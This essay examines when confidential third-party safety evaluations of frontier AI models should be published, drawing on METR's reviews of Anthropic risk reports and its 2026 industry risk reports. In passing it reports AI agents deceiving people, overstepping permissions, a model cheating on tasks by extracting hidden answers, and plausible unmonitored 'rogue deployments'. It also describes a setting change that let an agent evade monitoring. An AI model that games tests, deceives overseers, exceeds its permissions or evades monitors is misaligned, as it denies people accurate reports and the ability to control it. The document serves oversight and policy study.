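# When confidential AI safety evaluation results should be disclosed to the public

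## Who tests frontier AI models and what keeps the results private

In a third-party evaluation, an organisation other than the developer tests or reviews an artificial intelligence (AI) model or the developer's practices. Evaluations of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, mostly concern dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving the people who supervise the model. Developers use the results when they decide whether to release a model, and the results are also useful to outsiders. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, counts third-party evaluations among the key instruments for making the industry more transparent. But evaluators usually have to sign a contract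 with the developer before they can see unreleased models and internal documents, and that contract limits what they may tell anyone else.

### The evaluators and their work

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the field of frontier AI testing employs only a few hundred people full-time, at a handful of specialised non-profits and government institutes. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, began by measuring what AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer, can do. It now also studies whether agents might take actions nobody intended, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research concentrates on deception, SecureBio on biological risks, and Irregular, which OpenAI lists among its outside testing partners, on cybersecurity. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards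 and Innovation, test models before release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* credits them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers outside testing particularly valuable where the subject is classified and the developer lacks the data or expertise, which best describes testing by the government institutes.

Most of the work is testing a model, which the evaluator does by running its own tasks through an API, an interface for querying the model from other software. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final version and a "railfree" one, could read the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), and received OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. Evaluators often have little time. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5,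 according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

An evaluator can instead check the developer's own argument. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders could have repeated an experiment of that size, so OpenAI asked outside evaluators to criticise its methods and results, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). METR similarly reviews risk reports, in which a developer explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it considers the risk acceptable. It published reviews of two Anthropic reports between March and May 2026.

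Embedded assessments are newer and go deeper. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) defines them as evaluations in which outsiders get access like an employee's to internal systems, staff and documents, typically in the developer's offices. METR carried out the first in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. An evaluator working in the building may overhear conversations and see systems unrelated to the assessment. Deeper access improves the evaluation but also gives the developer more reason to want control over what the evaluator discloses.

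### What binds the evaluator

Developers usually keep results private through a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids the evaluator to reveal specified information without the developer's consent. OpenAI has published excerpts from its own agreements, which define confidential information broadly. It includes anything the tester comes across about the company's business, technology or research, the terms of the agreement itself, the outputs of unreleased models, and whatever the tester discovers by using those models. Testers may publish for research purposes only after OpenAI has approved the text in writing. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. The same excerpt allows disclosures required by law or court order, provided the tester tries to limit the disclosure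 and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding.

On paper, the company under test can veto publication of the tester's results. METR's account of the Sol evaluation gives some idea of how OpenAI uses this power. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. The two sides had informally agreed that the review would cover confidential material and intellectual property, not judgements about risk, and METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone. METR still warned readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that they should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. METR had put the same notice about approval on its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier.

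Redactions can be modest. METR staff member Lucas Sato listed those in the report on GPT-5 as details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that none of them affected the conclusions. That may well be right, but readers cannot check it without seeing the redacted material.

The earliest terms were more restrictive. METR has described its 2023 pilots with GPT-4 and Claude as informal exercises under NDA, in which it had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. METR had much more freedom with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and had no right to approve the final text. The companies could still redact non-public information about themselves,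 and each could leave the project silently at any time before it approved the release of any such information. METR flagged a redaction only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

An evaluator that wants to see the next model has to stay on good terms with the company that owns it. METR acknowledges that, for this reason, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions in that report, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Access seems to matter more than money here. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. METR takes no money from AI companies but makes heavy use of free access to their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*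 lists fifteen model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with the developer, and the other three concern Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, that anyone can download.

Evaluators also restrict themselves. METR sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". It most tightly restricts everything about an unreleased model, including what the model can do, when METR will test it and which company made it. Only the researchers on that evaluation can see the model's outputs, and they refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR shares its methods, tasks and infrastructure more widely among staff, and eventually publishes much of this work. Staff may not comment on a developer based on non-public information. Even denying access to one company's model can reveal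 information, because it narrows down whose model the evaluator might have. The policy also lists forecasting on public prediction markets as an easy mistake to make when staff may have inside knowledge of the subject. As a result of these restrictions, an evaluator who knows that a popular belief about a model is wrong may be unable to correct it.

### Trade secrets and the five kinds of finding

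An NDA can cover almost any information, but trade secret law is narrower. Under US federal law, business, scientific or technical information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have independent economic value because people who could profit from disclosing or using it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. An unpublished training technique easily fits this definition. A finding that a model deceives its users fits much less well. Publishing it might drive customers away, but that loss would come from embarrassment, and rivals would gain no know-how they could use. Much of what evaluators must keep confidential under contract may therefore not be a trade secret.

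An evaluation produces several things at once, and the case for publishing differs among them.

| Kind of finding | Interest in publishing | Interest in withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Overall conclusion, such as whether a model crosses a danger threshold | Customers, governments and the public can act on it | An unfavourable one may damage the developer's reputation or invite lawsuits |
| Supporting evidence: scores, incident records, interviews | Readers can judge whether the conclusion follows | It may contain internal data, and staff may speak less freely |
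| Method: tasks, prompts, scoring rules | Other researchers can repeat and criticise the test | Developers may train on published tasks, which spoils later tests |
| Technical details useful to competitors: model design, training methods, plans | Specialists sometimes need them to check a safety claim | Rivals could copy what the developer paid to learn |
| Details useful to attackers: ways round safeguards, gaps in monitoring | Other developers can look for the same weakness | Someone could exploit them before the developer closes the gap |

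The Sol evaluation shows how much a result can depend on the scoring method. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated often, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, but the range of 13 to 11,400 hours was so wide that the estimate was nearly useless. The 11.3-hour figure alone would have misled anyone who did not know how METR scored cheating.

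METR did not treat any of these figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR did not publish those scores, so readers cannot weigh part of the evidence for its public conclusion.

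One passage can also belong to more than one kind. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found that changing a single setting caused Anthropic's systems to misclassify an AI agent's activity, which made monitoring of it much less likely. This is good evidence that the monitoring was weak, but it also shows how to evade it. Such details can quickly become less dangerous, though. Anthropic fixed another monitoring bug less than 24 hours after METR identified it. Once a fix holds, the case for keeping the details secret is much weaker, whereas no comparable fix exists for information that would help competitors.

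### How much to publish, and to whom

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of publication. They wrote with embedded assessments in mind, but the levels suit other evaluations equally well.

At the lowest level of disclosure, the public isn't told that the review happened. The developer can still act on the findings and may be more willing to invite evaluators, but nobody outside can press it to fix anything. The next level is a statement that a review took place, with the developer's name, the purpose and the dates. People may mistake participation for a pass. A summary report adds the scope, the main findings, the access the evaluators had, the limitations and the recommendations, but not the detailed evidence. A detailed report adds the methods, specific findings, supporting evidence and open questions. It takes longer to prepare and to check for sensitive material, and it exposes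 more, but it is the only level that lets readers tell a well-supported conclusion from a tentative one. If the agreement has an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings, a planned report can be reduced to a statement that the work took place.

Different readers can receive different versions of a report. Brundage and colleagues suggest summaries or redacted versions for outsiders and full reports for company boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Confidential disclosure, in which selected recipients must not publish what they receive, suits material that is dangerous to publish but matters to someone with the power to respond. A regulator may be able to investigate or order repairs, which ordinary readers cannot do. A legislature can question the company or the government and change the law. Other researchers mostly need the method and enough data to check it, and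 can often do without the developer's technical secrets. In each case, the public has to trust that the recipient understood the material and acted on it.

### What reaches the public in practice

Brundage and colleagues surveyed reporting as of December 2025 and found it "sparse and inconsistent". Results usually reach the public through system cards, which developers publish alongside their models. Some cards name the outside evaluators, while others mention them only in general terms, and details of method are often missing. Format and substance vary both between developers and within a single developer. By some analyses, the quality of reporting has fallen over time. Contracts between developers and evaluators are almost always confidential and negotiated case by case, so an outsider who notices a gap usually cannot tell whether the evaluator never looked, found nothing, or lacked permission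 to publish.

The survey relies in places on its authors' own experience, and several of them work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which have an interest in more auditing and better reporting of it. But company statements support part of its account. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company declined to name the organisations it worked with on evaluation, while OpenAI named the UK and US institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs.

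Brundage and colleagues accept that some information is too hazardous to publish, but they maintain that this falls far short of explaining all the gaps in disclosure. For example, Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessments without naming the assessors, so outsiders could not tell whether those assessors were free to discuss the work. These omissions support their view, because an assessor's identity would rarely help an attacker. Google has since taken part by name in METR's four-company pilot.

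## METR's reviews of company risk reports, 2025 to mid-2026

Readers of a safety report cannot tell whether a blacked-out passage hides a trade secret or a weak argument, but an outsider who has read the full text can tell the public whether the missing passages matter. METR has done this with Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. METR's *Updates* list three such reviews between October 2025 and May 2026, and two more in autumn 2026, covering sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report. In early 2026 METR also went further, working with four companies and writing the risk assessment itself.

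### The October 2025 pilot

Anthropic's pilot report dealt with sabotage, the risk that a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In August 2025 it gave a small team at METR the draft and its planned redactions. It asked METR to comment publicly on the argument and the redactions without revealing anything confidential.

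According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report and a draft review of it by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR also saw sample data from earlier alignment tests and the internal evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 fell short of the company's threshold for dangerous autonomy. It could question Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel and was allowed to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

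Anthropic removed relatively little from the public version. It cut technical details of how it filters training data and trains its models, how one generation of models differs from the next, and how its internal research is going. It marked each cut where it occurred and said the cuts were meant to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. Readers of the public version can't check for unmarked cuts, but METR had both versions and confirmed that there were none.

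METR examined how much Anthropic had redacted, whether its public reasons were sound, and whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency. It also checked whether anything redacted was material to its own disagreements with the report. METR found that the stated reasons matched the redacted text and that the details would plausibly help competitors. It thought publishing them would have done little good for transparency or safety, or even some harm.

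Part of Anthropic's case for low risk was that Opus 4 did not differ dramatically in capability from the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, nor Opus 4.1 from Opus 4. To support this, Anthropic had estimated the growth in "effective compute", the amount of computation a developer would need to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this evidence for the public. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had shared such an estimate and gave some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, but omitted the estimate itself. METR considered that appropriate, even though the redactions to this evidence were the only ones material to its assessment. Because METR relied on redacted information in agreeing that the risk from Opus 4.1 was low, readers have to trust its judgment on that point without seeing that information.

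METR in turn had to trust much of what Anthropic told it. It could not directly verify the compute estimates. It also asked Anthropic to confirm an "assurance checklist" of assumptions. These included that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly hide a dangerous ability, that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose, and that METR had received everything a researcher would consider essential. METR published the list without the answers, so readers do not know which assumptions Anthropic confirmed. To check the answers, METR got permission to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen them. It had completed one interview by the time it published and found no substantial inconsistencies.

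Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure could teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning, where its supervisors look for them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is good evidence that outside questioning improves a risk report. It also means that other answers, which METR did not pursue as far, could be wrong even if the company gave them honestly.

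Under the NDA, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and changed nothing. METR agreed that the risk was low but listed three significant and nine minor issues with the argument. An earlier draft had listed six significant and seventeen minor issues, many of which Anthropic had addressed by improving its report. The published review covers only the last version METR received, so readers cannot see most of METR's initial objections.

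### Five marked passages in March 2026

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the version it first received in February and one of the version Anthropic revised in response. METR (2026) recommends the earlier review to readers. By comparing the two, readers can see that METR dropped two significant and six minor criticisms after the revision.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counts five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason. Anthropic labelled four of them "intellectual property protection" and the fifth "public safety reasons". METR mostly accepted the labels, but it noted that one of the four passages contained commercially sensitive information, not intellectual property. It would also have added "operational security" to the public safety label. These corrections are small, but most readers could not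 have found the error themselves because they see only the label.

METR thought publishing any of the five redacted passages would have some downside for Anthropic and would do little to improve the public's understanding of the risk. But it also thought Anthropic could release some of the information in one passage with little downside. So a company can have a good reason to redact a passage and still redact more than it needs to.

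Much of what METR learned was not in the report. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, which Anthropic answered privately. METR did not assess whether those answers belonged in the public text, but it did mark the criticisms it withdrew because of them. For example, Anthropic had reported a large improvement in how the model handled requests to help with AI safety research, which earlier models sometimes refused. METR objected that the report needed more analysis of the cause, then withdrew the objection after Anthropic privately supplied some information. Readers can therefore see that METR was satisfied, but they can't see the explanation itself.

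METR sometimes published the private information. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power, and METR disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. METR added that a basic human check had found the unscanned tasks no more worrying than the others. Readers can assess that figure for themselves, which they cannot do when a reviewer changes its mind without explaining why.

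Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5, in training and capabilities, to make dangerous goals very unlikely. METR disagreed, partly because of what Anthropic had told it privately about the changes in scale and training, and partly because of its own very uncertain measurements. During Anthropic's review of the text, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about those changes. METR made no other redactions and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information. That is probably true, but the missing information was evidence for METR's disagreement with Anthropic, and readers have most reason to want details where the two disagree.

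METR again agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. It found several of the supporting claims weak, and said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could have asked what happened to it. METR wants future agreements to drop the general veto and limit the company to redactions.

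### No marked passages in May 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also considered the risk that a model could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in some field. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable models because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate R&D. It used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to set an upper limit on its abilities, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

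METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that there were no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence: its internal tests of AI research ability, its monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and the survey, of which readers saw only a summary. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

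A summary can conceal important information even when nothing is redacted. Anthropic reported that none of the survey participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but METR saw the questions and found that the most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at nearly zero would have given the same answer. Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level. METR thought this wording could encourage them to understate the model's abilities.

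Five of the 16 had at first given a different answer, as Anthropic had already disclosed in the model's system card. Anthropic then contacted those five to clarify what they had meant, and four changed their answers. METR (2026) learned that the fifth never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing response as a no. METR thought it more accurate to say that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured the five, but it had received only summaries of those conversations.

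The section on automated R&D had no redactions and the sabotage report had five, but readers of the automated R&D section were probably worse off. METR found that the five redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions about sabotage, whereas the material left unmarked and out of the automated R&D section included the wording of the survey on which Anthropic's case chiefly rested. Redactions reveal only that a company wrote something and then removed it, so they don't show when survey questions were never included. A company that expected critics to count its redactions could therefore appear more open just by writing a less detailed report.

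Anthropic privately gave METR an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes. Both pointed towards lower risk, but they were missing from the report. METR found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research.

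METR again wrote two versions and recommends the original, which criticises the miscount. The updated version omits that criticism because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text. Anthropic had the same veto as in March, and METR made no redactions. METR described the survey in enough detail for readers to judge how little a "below 50%" proves. However, readers cannot check the monitoring results and must rely on METR's statement that Anthropic's summary was generally consistent with what METR saw.

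### The Frontier Risk Report, step by step

In all three reviews, Anthropic built the case that METR responded to and chose most of the evidence. In November 2025, METR (2025) set out a plan to instead periodically assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, and combine the results into public reports on the industry. The resulting report, published in May 2026, is over 300 pages long according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR structure the pilot and negotiate the agreements.

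The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside each company, and how fast progress was going. METR combined this with its own experiments and public sources.

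METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could use publicly, and could have it removed or anonymized. After that, METR wrote the public report and sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date, to notify them rather than to ask permission. It made minor edits in response to their comments, to correct details or add information.

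Under these terms, the companies could withhold their own information from the public report, but METR controlled its conclusions. If a company withheld the evidence for an unwelcome finding, METR could still publish the finding, but with less support. The private reports were not released, so readers cannot compare them with the public one to see what the companies removed. Readers of the Anthropic reviews could at least compare METR's criticisms with the company's own text.

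METR's main finding was that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without any human knowing about it or permitting it. The agents lacked the means to make one highly robust, but METR expected this to change considerably in the coming months. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to complete hard tasks, or to appear to have completed them. METR also published a chart of individual incidents with details of each, including some that the companies had reported to it privately, which let readers examine evidence they would otherwise not have had.

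### The redaction summary

METR opened its executive summary with a "redaction summary statement" that, except where the report explicitly noted otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". This practice had developed over the previous year. Sato's comment on the GPT-5 redactions, posted on an internet forum, was an informal forerunner. In the Anthropic reviews, METR made materiality one of its four criteria and addressed it in the text. By May 2026, METR was giving its answer in a formal statement, which it could qualify if something important was missing.

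The bar for a qualification was high, and METR called its decisions on this subjective. It acknowledged that several interesting details supporting its key claims had been removed without any note. Their removal would not change METR's conclusions, since METR had seen them, but it could well change how far readers are persuaded, since they see only what remains. The public can therefore learn from a redaction summary whether the evaluator's conclusion depends on hidden evidence, but not whether the published evidence is enough to support it.

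### Silent exit and other concessions

Companies could leave the pilot silently until they approved the use of their non-public information. METR wrote the private reports before it asked for that approval, so a company could apparently read its own assessment and then withdraw. Readers cannot tell whether any company besides the four named ones took part and then dropped out. If one with worse results did, the report would make the industry look safer than it was.

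Outsiders had a better chance of noticing if Anthropic vetoed one of the earlier reviews than if a company left the pilot, although the veto looks like the stronger power. METR was free to tell people that it was reviewing an Anthropic report, so they would have had reason to ask why a review never appeared. In the pilot, METR could publish whatever conclusions it liked about the companies that remained, but outsiders would have seen no sign that a company had left.

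METR disclosed all this itself and said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. It contested few redactions and dropped some unflattering claims because it needed to stay on good terms with the companies, which was also one reason it offered the silent exit. METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities and safety, though a customer or regulator would probably want to make them.

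One reader, commenting on METR's post, thought the footnote with these admissions might be the most important part of the report. The commenter thought it showed the limits of any voluntary scheme: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article on the report, adds that no US federal framework requires companies to submit to independent assessment of these internal risks. A company that disliked METR's terms could have declined to take part.

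METR had already responded to this point, writing that it stood by its claims and conclusions even in light of these considerations. This is fairly convincing for the main conclusion. METR was willing to publish the unflattering finding that agents at leading companies could plausibly start a rogue deployment, and a careful author might well drop a weak and marginal claim anyway. But METR describes no similar reason to leave out weak claims that flattered a company, so the report probably presents the companies somewhat more favorably than the full evidence would support. Readers also cannot check whether the claims METR dropped were as marginal as it believed.

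METR was less guarded when it wrote to its supporters. It called the report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date, and said that its access had allowed it to bound the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". It presumably meant caveats about the evidence, in which case the claim is reasonable, since METR had seen far more than before. But it did not mention the silent exit or the claims it had left out.

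The freedom to publish without a company's approval did not extend to METR's other work. A month after the Frontier Risk Report came out, METR needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The Sol evaluation relied partly on OpenAI's updated answers to the pilot's questionnaire, so OpenAI was giving METR much the same kind of information under two different sets of rules. METR had already called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and to the public, and in October 2026 it proposed its own terms.

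## The redacted Anthropic assessment and the UK Parliament's request

In May 2026, METR told readers of its Frontier Risk Report that, unless it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. But in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opened with a redaction summary stating that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. A committee of the UK House of Commons asked to see the redacted evidence, and Anthropic refused.

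METR had raised the subject six months earlier, in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. The report considered only whether a model could fully automate research. METR objected that research might speed up substantially before that point, and that this could also contribute to the danger. If each model helps to build the next, outsiders have less time to find out what a model can do before the company has a stronger one.

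### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff working at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment by the news site Bot Mutiny. The staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, the units of text companies use to measure model use, and METR used most of them for data analysis.

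Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. In the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) consider the findings significant because most information about AI and its risks has come from the AI companies themselves.

METR called its access to Anthropic's research data unprecedented. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The list includes measurements from different stages of training, the compute Anthropic spent on each, scores for internal models, the company's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

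Anthropic could still decline individual requests. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR worked instead from the company's records and employees' accounts, so even the unredacted report would rest on Anthropic's measurements of itself.

### An estimate with a wide range

Most of the METR team concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The evidence is much thinner for open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment to run next.

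The benchmark part of the estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many tests into a single score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The real uncertainty is larger than this interval, which covers uncertainty about each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. An index like this also needs an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, because ten points at the top of the scale may represent more or less improvement than ten points lower down. Under other assumptions, METR got figures from 1.1, which would mean that hardly anything had changed, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

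When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look bigger than it was.

The unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate. Adding the newer internal models made that reading much harder to defend and raised the estimate to about 1.9, from roughly 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. Anthropic let METR publish this part of the analysis even though it covered unreleased models.

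METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

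Employees who voted by emoji in informal Slack polls said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An employee who can set up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for it to run, and it may produce nothing useful.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR also had sole control of its methods and conclusions, unlike in the spring, when Anthropic could veto a whole review. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic received the full text on 22 October, two weeks before METR published the redacted version.

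METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said the table and notes in the text covered every redaction important to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove, so readers can learn that important evidence existed, but sometimes only vaguely what kind.

Faisal says the missing material included indicators of algorithmic progress, detailed analyses of what constrains Anthropic's research, and projections of future models' results. This list deserves some caution because Faisal misreads METR's range of 1.3 to 3 as a warning about further acceleration. But Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR's list of the data it received includes forecasts for a future model.

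The redactions affect METR's main conclusions unequally.

| METR's conclusion | What outsiders can examine | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | The estimate, its interval and the results under other assumptions | Anthropic's measurements of its own models |
| Improvement on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast overall | The benchmark estimate and METR's account of the interviews and polls | The non-public evidence that METR combined with them |
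| AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% | Some of the reasons for and against other causes | Part of the evidence that METR used to weigh those causes |
| No clear bottleneck would prevent further acceleration | Little beyond the conclusion | The analysis of the bottlenecks |

The conclusion about bottlenecks may matter most to a government, but it is the one for which the public has the least evidence. A government has time to write rules in the ordinary way if progress has doubled in speed but will soon level off, and it may not if nothing prevents a further increase.

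Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be true, but METR did not claim it, and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Another specialist could reasonably have interpreted the same evidence differently. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

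### Would the missing evidence help other developers?

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, reported reaching many of the same conclusions as METR. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to develop AI faster.

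This is an argument about safety as well as money. METR's findings are worrying because developers may build stronger models faster than anyone can learn to control them. A complete report could worsen the danger that METR was trying to measure. If it explained which uses of AI had sped up research at Anthropic, which obstacles had turned out not to matter, and which early measurements predicted a successful model, other developers could save months of trial and error. Some of them might take fewer precautions than Anthropic, and nobody could withdraw the information once it was published.

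Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and might well have shared less if METR had insisted on publishing everything. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the assessment at all. METR's conclusion probably benefited from evidence that METR could see only by agreeing not to publish it.

A company concerned only with its market position could give the same reason as Anthropic. Almost anything that would speed up a rival is also commercially valuable, so outsiders cannot tell which motive led to a particular redaction. The reason also fits some of the missing material better than the rest. A rival could use an analysis of bottlenecks to decide where to spend its money, and might learn a technique from detailed measurements of algorithms. A forecast of a future model's scores would help it anticipate Anthropic's progress but would reveal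 very little about how to match the model.

Secrecy also has drawbacks for safety. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds no consensus among experts on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. CSET considers existing evidence, including benchmarks, insufficient and recommends better access to indicators of how far companies have automated their research. It concedes that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works. That weakens the case for publishing everything, but it is also a reason to let people with different assumptions see the data.

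Specialists who had only public information seem to have underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Governments relying on the same information were unlikely to do better than people who study the question full-time.

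### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had published its own account of the acceleration in its August 2026 risk report. It disclosed that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported. It also said that AI assistance had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

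METR had the private version of the same report, which was less definite than the public one. As Brinsa recounts, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

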